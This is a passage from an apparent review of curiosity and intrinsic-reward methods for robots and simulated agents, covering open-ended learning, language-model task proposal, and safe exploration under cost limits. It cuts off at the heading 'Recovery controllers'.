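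The corrected combination had an error 14.5 per cent lower than that of visual curiosity alone, and reached that method's final accuracy after about four million steps. Over three runs, the corrected combination's results had a standard deviation of about 4 per cent. The 14.5 per cent improvement is large by comparison, but the 3.7 per cent advantage of prediction error over visual curiosity could easily be due to chance.

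The correction deals with a bias towards large movements. A wide swing of the arm changes the image more than a small movement of a finger, so the world model usually makes a larger error in predicting it. An arm rewarded for raw error therefore learns to swing widely whether or not it learns anything from doing so. Zarifis and colleagues train another network to estimate the usual error b for the current image and action, and compare it with the actual error e:

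r = max(0, log e − log b)

Suppose a wide swing has an error of 0.8, which is usual for such swings, and a finger movement has an error of 0.2, where 0.05 is usual. The raw reward is four times as large for the swing as for the finger movement. The corrected reward is 0 for the swing and log 4, or 1.39, for the finger movement. In the examples shown, the corrected reward also led to smoother movement.

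Learning Progress Monitoring uses nearly the same two terms in the opposite order. It rewards predictions that are better than an earlier model would have made, while this formula rewards predictions that are worse than usual. Because this formula also sets negative values to zero, noise can still produce a small reward. If the usual error for static is 1.0, frames with errors of 0.9 and 1.1 give rewards of 0 and 0.10, which average 0.05. The experiments included no source of static, so they did not test how much this matters.

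The researchers then put objects in the scene and continued training for a million steps. The arm with the combined reward moved objects more often than the arm with visual curiosity alone (18 per cent more often, counting only movements of more than 5 centimetres), and its reconstruction error was about 10 per cent lower. Part of the advantage came from starting with a better vision network, but the visual-curiosity arm's error was still 5 per cent higher when it started with the same network. The researchers have not yet tested whether the better reconstructions help an arm with any task.

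### Learning to follow commands

Tinker and colleagues trained a simulated robot to connect its movements with words. It had two wheels, a two-jointed arm, touch sensors and a camera with only 16 × 16 pixels. Each command combined one of six verbs, six colours and five objects, as in "push left the red pillar", which makes 180 possible commands. The robot practised 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120.

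A robot could succeed on the untrained commands only by recombining words it had learned separately. Each attempt lasted at most 30 steps. The robot received a reward for success. It also heard a tutor's voice name whatever goal it had achieved, even the wrong one. A robot told to push the red pillar could therefore learn the word for a blue cone if it pushed that instead.

One group of robots had full curiosity, a reward for information gained from any sense, including the tutor's voice. After 60,000 rounds of training, these robots succeeded on 85.1 per cent of attempts at commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41 per cent for robots without curiosity. Both groups also received a reward for varied movement, so random variation in movement does not explain the gap.

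After another 60,000 rounds of training, the robots without curiosity reached a success rate of 80.8 per cent. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the practice the robots needed but was not essential for combining words in new ways. The saving would still be valuable outside a simulator, where 60,000 rounds could last up to 500 hours if each step took one second.

Vocabulary size made at least as much difference. With four verbs, four colours and three objects, success on untrained commands fell to 29 per cent. The robots still practised a third of all commands, but that was only 16 of 48, so each verb appeared in about four practised commands instead of ten. The experiment does not separate the benefit of a richer vocabulary from that of more examples of each word.

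In another experiment, the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. Nine out of ten robots at first improved on these exceptions, then got worse as they applied the general rule to them, and finally improved again. Children go through a similar phase when they start to say "goed" after using "went" correctly.

### A comparison with fruit flies

A reward can help a robot learn without resembling what drives an animal. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 different intrinsic rewards and compared the results with recordings of nine real flies. Every tenth of a second, the simulated fly chose one of seven built-in movements, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming.

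In the earlier experiment with real flies, each fly walked on a floating ball in the dark with its head held in place. Activity in one brain region gave some indication of whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. The researchers put their simulated flies on a virtual ball, switched off their vision and smell, and tried to predict turns in the same way, where guessing would be right half the time. They also checked how well the fly's earlier movement alone predicted the turn.

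| | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Skill discovery (DIAYN) | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need") gives the agent a skill number at the start of each episode. It rewards the agent for reaching states from which a classifier can guess the number, and for varying its actions. Simulated flies trained with DIAYN turned too predictably, but their internal activity predicted their turns better than their movement did, by about the same factor as in real flies. With Never Give Up, internal activity predicted turns no better than movement did. Nine of the 20 rewards produced flies that never turned or turned only one way.

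DIAYN also matched the differences between individual flies. Some real flies turn mostly left and others mostly right, and the nine skills tested had a similarly wide range of turning preferences. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may keep to one simple strategy while the population as a whole explores widely. This is speculative, since the evidence comes from nine flies.

The simulated fly kept the same skill for a whole 30-minute run, which may explain why its turns were so predictable. This schedule does not explain the range of preferences, because an untrained network and another skill-discovery method also followed it and showed much less variety.

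The test also favours some rewards over others, because a fly walking in the dark with nothing to smell encounters little that is new. It therefore compares models of spontaneous turning more than models of interest in new things. Keller and colleagues cite a zebrafish study in which a reward with two timescales of novelty reproduced both exploration and activity across the brain. They also found that competency rewards, the group that includes DIAYN, were the weakest family for building world models. The reward that best reproduces a fly's behaviour may therefore be a poor choice for a robot.

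### Results on physical robots

The agents in the preceding four studies were all simulated. Researchers rarely use curiosity alone on physical robots, and usually combine it with training in simulation, a task reward or instructions from another model.

In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a Franka arm for gaining information about physical quantities. The arm handled three cubes to estimate their mass, friction and weight distribution. It then had to pick the cube with the most friction and balance the stacked cubes, which toppled if it misjudged their centre of mass by 2 centimetres.

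Seeking as much information as possible worked badly because some quantities are hard to tell apart. A cube that barely moves when the arm pushes it might be heavy or might have a rough underside. The method measures how strongly the result of an action depends on each quantity, then subtracts whatever another quantity could explain equally well. For mass m and friction f, the useful information about mass is

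I = F_mm − F_mf² / F_ff

Here F_mm and F_ff measure how much the result depends on mass and friction, and F_mf measures how similar their effects are. Suppose a push has F_mm = 10, F_ff = 10 and F_mf = 9. The total, F_mm + F_ff, is 20, but the useful information about mass is only 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. Lifting the cube might have F_mm = 4 and no overlap with friction, so all 4 units are useful. An arm that maximises the total would therefore push the cube, even though lifting it gives more useful information about its mass.

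The full method succeeded in 89 per cent of trials, compared with 17 per cent for a version that ignored the overlap and 8 per cent for one that sought information about everything. A version with the same reward but a standard physics model instead of a learned one succeeded in 42 per cent, so the learned model mattered as well. Each method had six trials with each of three arrangements of the cubes. Some of the percentages do not correspond to a whole number of successes in 18 trials, so the exact rates are doubtful, but the differences are large.

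Yu and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot with a broken axle, towing a cart of rocks, and in a forest. Their method again had the highest success rate, and a reward for disagreement among models also did well. In both experiments, the policy and the world model had already been trained in simulation. Someone also had to list the physical quantities the robot might investigate.

In *PlayWorld*, a robot arm played on its own for up to eight hours at a time, including overnight. A vision-language model used images of the table to propose tasks, such as stacking the blocks, and a second model turned these instructions into movements. Odd wording led to unusual behavior, so the researchers deliberately varied the instructions. The system used no intrinsic reward, and much of the data was repetitive.

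The resulting world model was still good enough to train policies in, and this training raised their success rates on the real arm by up to 65 per cent. A model trained on demonstrations had seen few failures and often predicted success when the real arm would have failed. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) concludes that a world model needs both play and demonstrations, because play includes failures and recoveries that demonstrations leave out, but it may lack the structure of useful tasks.

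Legged robots have learned varied ways of moving. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot for five hours without a simulator. The robot kept a collection of 4,096 descriptions of its posture. Whenever it added a new one, it removed the entry most similar to another, so the collection became more diverse. It then learned to move forward as well as possible while matching different descriptions, which gave it many different gaits.

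The researchers then disabled some of its joints and let it search its gaits for one that still worked. It did better than the comparison methods in three of five kinds of damage, and in one case recovered within eight attempts. These results come from only two runs. The robot was rewarded for moving forward and had a hand-written definition of safe postures, and Grillotti and colleagues point out that nothing rewarded it directly for finding new gaits.

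Another four-legged robot, in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025), jumped over a 46-centimetre gap, climbed a 25-centimetre platform and crawled under a low obstacle. It had learned these skills in simulation, where failed jumps cause no damage. The robot that learned in the real world needed a person to carry it back whenever it left its training area.

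## What keeps the learning open-ended

The agents described so far explored for a fixed time, and researchers then tested what they had learned. Open-ended learning would require them to keep gaining skills if they ran for longer. Exploration often stops producing new skills while the intrinsic reward stays positive. There may be little left to learn in the environment, the agent may be unable to retain or combine its skills, or it may be rewarded for trivial differences as if they were new.

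### Rewards that outlast the learning

Rescaling rewards can hide the fact that learning has stopped. Some programs rescale novelty scores within each batch of attempts by subtracting the batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose three of the arm's attempts have novelty scores of 10, 20 and 30, which become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Much later, when the arm does nearly the same thing every time, the scores might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which also become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. As Belikov points out, such a reward can keep ranking attempts while behaviour becomes less varied.

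Without rescaling, a bonus can still favour variety that teaches the agent nothing. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then goes blank. In play mode, the agent never finds this out, but its button presses make the display show changing digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it learns nothing from these changes.

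If an agent receives a bonus of 1/√N the Nth time it sees a given reading, then over 100 readings it earns a total of 18.6 from a blank display and 34.6 from a display that shows four readings equally often. The bonus keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Viteri and colleagues prove that, in their example, an agent that maximises a count-based bonus over 64 or more steps always skips the inspection. Rewards for improbable observations and for empowerment, which is the influence of the agent's actions on what happens next, also favour the changing display. These proofs describe the best policy for each reward, which a learning algorithm may not find.

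### Environments that run out

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses the term "learning wall" for the point at which training stops helping because the agent has only a finite set of challenges. Adding more options does not always remove the wall. Suppose the arm had an endless supply of different pushes, each with its own unrelated reward. After T trials, it could do little better than repeat the best push so far. Naming one push out of T takes log₂ T bits, which is about 10 bits after a thousand trials and 20 after a million. Zhu and Van Roy prove that when the options are unrelated, useful information grows at most logarithmically with the number of trials, so this environment is not open-ended by their definition.

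One example of an open-ended environment works like an endless row of switches. Each switch that is on adds a hidden amount to the reward, −1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent can turn on any finite number of switches at once. About one switch in six increases the reward. The agent can leave a helpful switch on while it tests others, so the gains accumulate. It also has to widen its search at a suitable pace. It runs out of useful things to learn if it only ever considers a fixed set of switches, but if it considers them all at once, a standard algorithm cannot choose an action, because turning on one more switch always looks better.

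### Building skills on skills

Physical skills can add up in a similar way. Suppose the ball is beyond the arm's reach and a stick is on the table. The arm must grasp the stick, place its end behind the ball and pull. If each step succeeds by chance once in 100 tries, all three succeed together once in a million (100³) tries. At ten seconds per try, the arm would need 116 days on average to get the ball once.

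Now suppose the arm practises each step until it succeeds nine times out of ten. The first lucky grasp takes 100 tries on average. The first correct placement of the stick then takes another 111, and the first successful pull another 123. Even with 1,000 practice tries for each of the first two skills, the total is about 2,300 tries, or six and a half hours.

For this saving, the arm must practise grasping before doing so brings it any closer to the ball, and an intrinsic reward can give it a reason to. The arm must also remember how to grasp. If its success at grasping falls from 90 to 10 per cent while it learns to place the stick, the average wait for a first pull rises from 123 tries to 1,111. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026) argues that a developing robot has to balance learning new things, consolidating old ones and expanding its range.

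An agent can also lose some abilities while improving overall. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent used its practice at night to edit itself, and the next day attempted tasks it had never practised. It completed 45.2 per cent of attempts with the edit and 41.6 per cent without it. The success rate rose on 60 per cent of the tasks but fell on 29 per cent. Some of these losses may be due to chance, and a single edit does not show whether further edits would add to the gains.

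*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's progress by how well its skills combine. By this measure, an agent advances if it can do more varied and complicated things with a smaller set of reusable parts. According to *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), an agent can keep improving within a fixed way of representing the world without becoming open-ended. A robot arm that represents objects only by their positions could predict those positions ever more accurately and still have no way to represent that a stick is stiff and a sponge is soft. The paper adds that a finite machine cannot be an unlimited source of novelty, so some novelty may have to come from outside it.

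### Agents that set their own goals

In goal babbling, a robot picks its own targets from a range that a person has defined. In *tinyDSM* (Kobelrausch, Miedler and Jantsch, 2026), a robot of 36 cubic centimetres chose which skill to practise based on novelty, progress and difficulty. It could start on a skill only after learning its prerequisites. Within 15 minutes, it progressed from straight movements and turns to geometric patterns. However, the researchers had drawn up the network of possible skills beforehand, and it stayed fixed while the robot ran, so once the robot had learned them all, it would have had no new skill to choose.

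Language models can propose goals that nobody listed in advance. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes RATs, a system in which several language-model agents control a robot by writing programs. One agent proposes tasks based on the scene, the skills already learned and past failures. Others plan the chosen task, write the code, check each step and diagnose what went wrong before trying again. The system saves working code in a library for later use.

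RATs chooses the task with the highest score on

score = novelty × 4r(1 − r)

The novelty of each combination of an object and a skill is 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier attempts with that combination. The program averages this over all the combinations a task needs. The average success rate of the required skills is r, so the second factor is highest when r is one half. For the arm, the scores might be:

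| Task | Earlier attempts | Novelty | r | 4r(1 − r) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block | 99 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Lift the lid off the tin | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Balance the ball on the block | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The arm would practise with the lid. But the average r can mislead. If a task needs one skill that always works and another that never does, r is one half, so the task gets the highest possible learnability score even though it is impossible.

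After playing, RATs succeeded on 43.8 per cent of attempts in one set of simulated tasks, compared with 23.2 per cent for CaP-Agent0, a simpler program-writing agent. In another set, the rates were 38 and 21 per cent. The differences reflect RATs' extra planning and checking as well as the skills they learned in play. Stronger evidence that play helps comes from giving CaP-Agent0 the skill library, which raised its success rate by 8.9 percentage points in a simulator where RATs had never played and by 8.8 points in preliminary tests on a real robot.

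How a program combines novelty with reachability also matters. *SUN* (2026) selects goals by how novel and how reachable they are. In a version that adds the two, the novelty term shrinks as visits accumulate, until reachability dominates and the agent stops heading for rare states. This version usually did worse than the full method, but it did best in a pendulum task, where reaching a rare state means repeatedly passing through familiar ones.

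### Generating environments to fit the learner

A program can also generate new environments as the agent improves. POET, introduced in 2019, gradually alters obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. It keeps only new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and favours those unlike earlier ones. A walker trained on one course sometimes does better on another than the walker trained there, so POET also transfers walkers between courses. People still chose the kinds of obstacle, the reward for walking and the limits on difficulty.

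XLand, from 2021, generates three-dimensional worlds and games for agents with simulated bodies, and selects training tasks that suit their current ability. Its designers supplied the physics, the objects and the set of conditions from which the program builds goals. AdA trained in a later version of XLand, and its new abilities began to level off after about a month. A particular learner can therefore begin to run out of new things to learn even when the space of tasks is very large.

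Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is this machine playing?* that systems of this kind still rely on an engineered signal or generator to define progress. Similarly, most robots that set their own goals still get their high-level purposes from their designers, according to *From Language to Drives* (2026).

### Language models as judges of interest

Choosing tasks of suitable difficulty does not remove trivial ones. If the table held blocks in 50 colours, there would be 2,450 ways to put a block of one colour on a block of another. An arm whose skills did not carry over between colours could make progress on each of these tasks without learning anything except stacking. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2024) argue that countless tasks like these remain even after a program selects for learning progress. Their system uses a language model to pick out the learnable tasks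 that are also interesting, meaning worthwhile and new. They reason that the model has absorbed human judgements of interest from its training text.

Voyager prompted a language model to explore the game Minecraft. The model proposed tasks, wrote programs to carry them out, and stored the programs that worked for later use. No one fixed the skills or the order of tasks in advance, but people wrote the prompt and chose the game.

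Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, accept that language models work in practice as judges of interestingness, but doubt that this will generalise. A task that would teach a person something may not teach a machine anything, and current language models have no direct access to what they are about to learn. A model might recommend that a robot arm open a tin when the arm could learn more from squeezing a sponge.

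Language models may also get stuck on interesting patterns. In Picbreeder, people steered the evolution of images by picking the ones they liked. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* used AI agents in place of people. The agents often identified interesting patterns but were more likely than people to get trapped in them. The experiment used images, so the result may not carry over to robots.

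OMNI also does poorly on tasks that need several steps. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) tested methods in a simulated kitchen on 98 human-written tasks, such as storing utensils or frying sliced potatoes. The agent trained with OMNI succeeded on 2.9 per cent of attempts at three-step tasks, and never on tasks with four or more steps. The paper presents a rival method, which defines new skills in terms of earlier ones. Still, the result fits the example of the stick, because suggesting an interesting task does not help an agent that lacks the skills leading up to it.

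### Thirty hours without a task

Cloos and colleagues gave a language model even less direction. They connected a coding assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.7, to a simulated body on an island with raised platforms, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They described the agent in a text file as curious and easily bored, but gave it no task or reward. Thirteen copies ran for 30 hours each. Every hour, the island and the assistant's working context were reset, and only the agent's own notes and programs remained.

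The agents climbed, built towers, invented sports and tested how objects behaved. The researchers then gave them four tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had no experience of the island. One task was to build as many five-cube towers as possible. The twelve available cubes are enough for only two, but throwing the rock hard produces more. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the inexperienced ones. When the researchers deleted every mention of the rock technique from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks did not change. Six agents also discovered that throwing a cube in mid-jump sends it much higher, which the island's designers had not known.

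The notes also preserved mistakes. One agent had recorded that stacking cubes was unreliable, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted this claim. Another never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never stood on one in 30 hours.

From its fifteenth hour, one agent mostly laid patterns on the ground, making a different one each hour, such as a star, an octagon or a constellation. A count of distinct patterns would have kept rising, but the agent was using the same objects and much the same technique, so it is unclear how much it was still learning. The agents also received exact positions as text and had ready-made commands such as "pick up" and "throw", so they did not have to learn to control a body.

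### Does learning progress make novelty redundant?

An arm that had learned to stack objects in general would make no further progress when given new colours, so a reward for progress would fade, while a reward based on counting new combinations would not. This raises the question of whether an agent that keeps making progress needs a separate reward for novelty. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) bases curiosity on progress alone. It defines valuable patterns as those the agent can currently get better at predicting or compressing, which excludes both random and trivial patterns.

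Herrmann and Schmidhuber also prefer progress to counting. They argue that an agent rewarded for rare observations ends up visiting everything equally often, after which its learning stagnates. They measure progress as compression, the fall in the total number of bits needed to describe the agent's model and, given that model, the data. Suppose the model takes 1,000 bits and the data 9,000. After the arm studies how the ball rolls, the model might take 1,200 bits and the data 8,000, so the total falls from 10,000 to 9,200 and the reward is 800 bits. Their account leaves little need for a novelty reward, though they do not call one redundant.

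A theorem by Viteri and colleagues gives this position some support. If the agent considers finitely many possible worlds and gives each a nonzero probability, its total undiscounted expected information gain rises whenever its exploration strictly improves. In this ideal case, the agent needs no novelty bonus. But they also construct examples in which some rewards for changing beliefs are larger for partial evidence that arrives in stages than for complete evidence that arrives at once.

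The main argument for keeping novelty is that an agent can measure progress only on things it has already tried, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves call an important drawback. They propose predicting future progress from past progress, and prove that, in an abstract model of computation, the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Their experiments used simple computational systems, not robots. A robot arm that predicted progress this way might give up on a lid that needs 500 attempts before the first success.

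*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* also treats novelty as a separate requirement, since an agent can keep improving without gaining any new distinctions. But *Dynamic Intelligence Ceilings* (2026) argues that novelty unconnected to solving problems does not guarantee progress. Both points seem right. Current robots can't calculate in advance what they would learn, so novelty helps them find untried activities with little computation, and progress is a better guide to which ones to practise more. The experiments in which adults and four-year-olds responded to both signals fit this use of novelty and progress for different purposes.

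### Is varied sampling curiosity?

A language model can produce a different proposal each time simply because it picks words partly at random. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that this is random exploration. In their view, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions because it expects them to improve its predictions, and retain the improvement after the observations have left its working context. To be curious in an open-ended way, it must also choose for itself what to investigate.

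Voyager is not curious by this standard. Its skill library grows, but it has no component that checks predictions about the game, so it cannot choose actions for the information they would provide. WorldLLM comes closer because it keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, revises them after each set of observations and seeks out events they predict badly. A version that rewarded learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. But people still define the range of hypotheses, so Amayuelas and colleagues do not count WorldLLM as curious in the open-ended sense.

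One objection is that a language model's predictions do improve as observations build up in its context, even though its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that the model does not choose actions to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the context is cleared. They cite the policy that Elmoznino and colleagues trained on progress rewards as a step towards choosing such actions, but one that works only when actions do not change the environment.

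The island agents are a harder case. Their skills survived hourly resets but disappeared when the researchers deleted the relevant notes, a check similar to the test that Amayuelas and colleagues propose for retention. Some agents also appeared to act in order to learn. One found that cubes flew further when thrown during a jump, predicted that they would fly less far when thrown during a fall, and tested the prediction. But Cloos and colleagues measured success at tasks, not the accuracy of predictions, and did not test whether the agents prefer the more informative of two equally useful actions. For systems whose inner workings are unclear, Amayuelas and colleagues recommend concluding only that nobody has yet demonstrated curiosity, which also fits the island agents.

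## Dangerous exploration and ways to limit it

The agents on the island could throw rocks and leap off platforms freely because the island was reset every hour, but a physical arm that sweeps a glass jar off its table breaks the jar permanently. Novelty and surprise rewards do not depend on whether harm is reversible, and they are often highest where accidents happen.

### Why danger attracts an exploring agent

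An agent usually has little experience of dangerous places, partly because accidents cut its visits short. Suppose the arm has pushed the jar 400 times in the middle of the table and once at the edge. A novelty bonus of 1/√N is 0.05 in the middle and 1 at the edge. The arm's world model has trained on too few falls to predict them well, so rewards for prediction error or for disagreement among models are higher at the edge too. Rewarding raw prediction error adds to the danger by encouraging wide swings of the arm.

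Burda and colleagues recorded the novelty bonus throughout one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Many of its spikes came when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. They also let the agent count novelty in later games, which makes sense when an agent that dies loses only the time needed to play back to the same place. A robot with the same setting would be trained as if its destruction were only a short delay.

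An agent normally learns that it has overrated an action by trying it, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. A novelty bonus also takes many visits to shrink. If the bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state, it takes 100 visits to drop to 0.1. Outside simulation, an agent would not survive falling off a cliff that many times.

### How small risks add up

If every step carries the same independent probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n steps is

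(1 − p)^n

If each step carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of fatal damage, a robot's chance of surviving 10,000 steps is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent. A robot that acts 60 times a second takes that many steps in less than three minutes. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps, it needs a risk of about one in a million per step. To have the same chance of surviving a million steps, it needs a risk of about one in 100 million per step.

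Trial and error is a poor way to find out whether a robot's risk of an accident is very low. Ruling out a risk above one in a million per step with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million steps without an accident. But real risks are concentrated in certain places and movements, so a robot can greatly reduce its total risk if it can recognise them.

### Curiosity and control on a grid with lava

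In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tested how well different intrinsic rewards limit dangerous exploration. Their simulated agent moved around a grid by stepping forward or turning left or right. Lava ended the episode, and ice made the agent slip at random. The agent started in a corner behind a bottleneck of walls and lava. It could reach a larger area further on by a shortcut across ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

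One version of the agent sought novelty, measured by how small a share of its visits a state accounted for. Another sought the information gain it expected from its next move. A third sought empowerment, the amount of influence an agent's actions can have on its future states. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced this measure in 2005. For one step ahead, it is

E(s) = max_ω I(S′; A | s), where I(S′; A | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

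Here s is the current state, A the action, S′ the next state, and ω the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. The first entropy measures how varied the next state is, and the second measures how uncertain the next state remains once the action is known. The maximum is over all choices of ω.

Suppose the arm has four pushes, each meant to send the block to a different spot. If every push works as intended, empowerment is 2 bits. If each push reaches its intended spot 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent of the time, empowerment is 0.64 bits. On a patch of oil where all four spots are equally likely whatever the arm does, empowerment is zero. Unlike novelty, empowerment does not fade as a place becomes familiar.

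In the first experiment, the agent knew its exact position and direction, and only had to learn what its actions did. Mantiuk and colleagues ran each version five times for 10,000 steps. The information seeker discovered the most states but often died, because it kept trying to predict where it would slip on the ice and slid into the lava. In theory, the information gain from ice should fade once the agent has learned the odds of each outcome, but here it lasted long enough to be fatal. The empowerment seeker stayed in its starting state, so it never died but explored almost nothing.

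An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided uncontrollable places once it had recognised them. It discovered more states per death than the information seeker. Discoveries per death is a reasonable measure for an agent that can start again, but not for a robot, because 200 discoveries with ten deaths score the same as 20 discoveries with one.

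The advantage of the sum was weaker when the agent learned its own representation of the grid from images, using DreamerV3. The empowerment seeker now explored the whole corner room but still never got through the bottleneck. The DreamerV3 agent also used rougher versions of both measures, calculating information gain only after each move and empowerment as if it chose its actions at random.

Mantiuk and colleagues then trained the image-based agents on simpler grids and tested them on new layouts with an extrinsic reward. Novelty and information gain worked best where nothing was random, and empowerment worked best where obstacles moved or changed places at random. In the predictable grids, the agent seeking empowerment settled in an area far from walls and lava. In the random ones, it had to keep moving to stay in control, so it explored more. Combinations of information gain and empowerment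 generally did at least as well as either alone.

Adding empowerment makes dangerous states less attractive but does not rule them out. An agent that maximises the sum of information and empowerment will still go to a state beside the lava if that state offers enough information.

### Limits on expected cost

A constraint is stricter than a reward, because nothing the agent learns can make up for exceeding it. The most common kind asks the agent to

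maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the expected total reward of an episode under the policy π, J_c is the expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. The designer defines the cost, for example as 1 for each fall, so the limit covers only the harms the designer thought to include.

A limit on expected cost applies to the average over episodes, so it permits individual accidents. If each fall ends the episode and has a cost of 1, a policy that falls in one episode out of 20 exactly meets a limit of 0.05. Over 1,000 episodes, it will fall about 50 times. If the cost measures damage, a policy can meet the limit with 99 harmless episodes and one crash whose cost is 100 times the limit.

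Adding up danger scores over an episode can also hide a failure. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) use a score that is negative in safe states and positive in failed ones. An episode with scores of −0.5, −0.5 and 0.6 sums to −0.4, which looks safe even though the robot failed. They therefore train their agent to keep the highest score (here 0.6) low, instead of the sum.

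Many algorithms given a safety limit meet it only after learning has finished, and some never do. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested two standard algorithms with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Both met it with a simulated two-dimensional cheetah. With a simulated four-legged Go1 robot, one ended up averaging 0.96 falls per episode, about 19 times the limit. The robot fell 37,364 times while training with that algorithm, more than twice as often as with an ordinary learning algorithm that had no limit.

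*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), presents a method intended to keep the expected cost within the limit in every episode of learning. The robot starts with a cautious policy that is already safe but doesn't perform very well. Before each new action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the robot switches to the cautious policy immediately.

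Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot has incurred a cost of 4. It may make a sharp turn estimated to add 5, but not one estimated to add 7. Each estimate includes a penalty for the world model's uncertainty. As the robot gathers data, the penalty shrinks and the estimate of 7 might fall to 5, which would allow the second turn.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw several models of the robot's movement that all fit the data, and require a policy to meet the limit in every one. If the limit is 10 and five models predict costs of 3, 4, 4, 6 and 12, the robot rejects the policy because of the 12, even though the average is only 5.8.

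Both papers prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proofs require an initial policy that is safe under every model the robot considers plausible, and a known bound on how complicated the robot's true movement can be. Vignola and colleagues point out that without such assumptions, no policy could be certified as safe.

Both groups tested their methods on a real remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind tyres. Wendl and colleagues started from a policy trained in a physics simulator. Over five runs, the car roughly doubled its initial reward and stayed within the cost limit. Vignola and colleagues started from recorded drives, and over three runs their car also improved without exceeding the limit. A version that checked only the average prediction had higher costs.

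The cars used groups of neural networks to estimate uncertainty, and nobody has proved that such estimates are reliable. The experiment by Vignola and colleagues limited the energy the car lost in collisions, so the car could bump a tyre and still satisfy the limit.

### Expanding from a known safe region

Other methods set a limit for every state the robot enters. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, describe one for robots that may slip or push objects whose weight they do not know:

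1. The robot starts in a region where it can always stay safe, and measures the danger at places it visits.
2. It estimates the danger elsewhere, with a margin of error. A state passes only if even the top of the margin is below a set threshold.
3. The robot rejects any state from which it cannot get back without risking a slip into a state that failed the previous step.
4. It also rejects states that it cannot reach without running the same risk.
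5. It visits a state inside the safe region where a measurement would reveal most about unproven states on the way to its goal. It then repeats the process.

The second step relies on danger changing gradually. Suppose the threshold is 4, the danger at one spot is at most 2.5, and danger rises by at most 1 per metre. Then the danger does not exceed the threshold in any state within 1.5 metres of that spot.

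In a world divided into separate states, the method keeps the robot out of unsafe states with high probability and always leaves it a way back. It must be given the starting region, the threshold, how fast danger can change and how likely each slip is. It also needs a sensor that detects danger before it is too late, which is possible with a slope that steepens gradually but not with a hidden trapdoor.

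The table compares simulation results for the method and an earlier one that ignores random slips. For the arm, it shows the more cautious of two settings.

| Simulated test | Earlier method: reached goal | Earlier method: became unsafe | New method: reached goal | New method: became unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot on a grid, 80 trials | 35% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Ground robot moving continuously, 425 trials | 41.8% | 49.8% | 70.4% | 6.8% |
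| Arm among objects of unknown weight, 55 trials | 36.4% | 50.9% | 76.4% | 0% |

The grid test was hard because the robot moved as intended only 35 per cent of the time. There were no failures in 80 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 4 per cent. The other two tests used a simpler version of the method that does not guarantee a way back, so the robot could get stuck.

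Shinde and colleagues also tested their method on a real Franka arm, which had to push its way past crisp cans with hidden weights inside. In both arrangements they tried, the arm reached the other side without tipping a can too far, while an arm that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over. These results show that the method can run on hardware, but two arrangements are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

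### Recovery controllers

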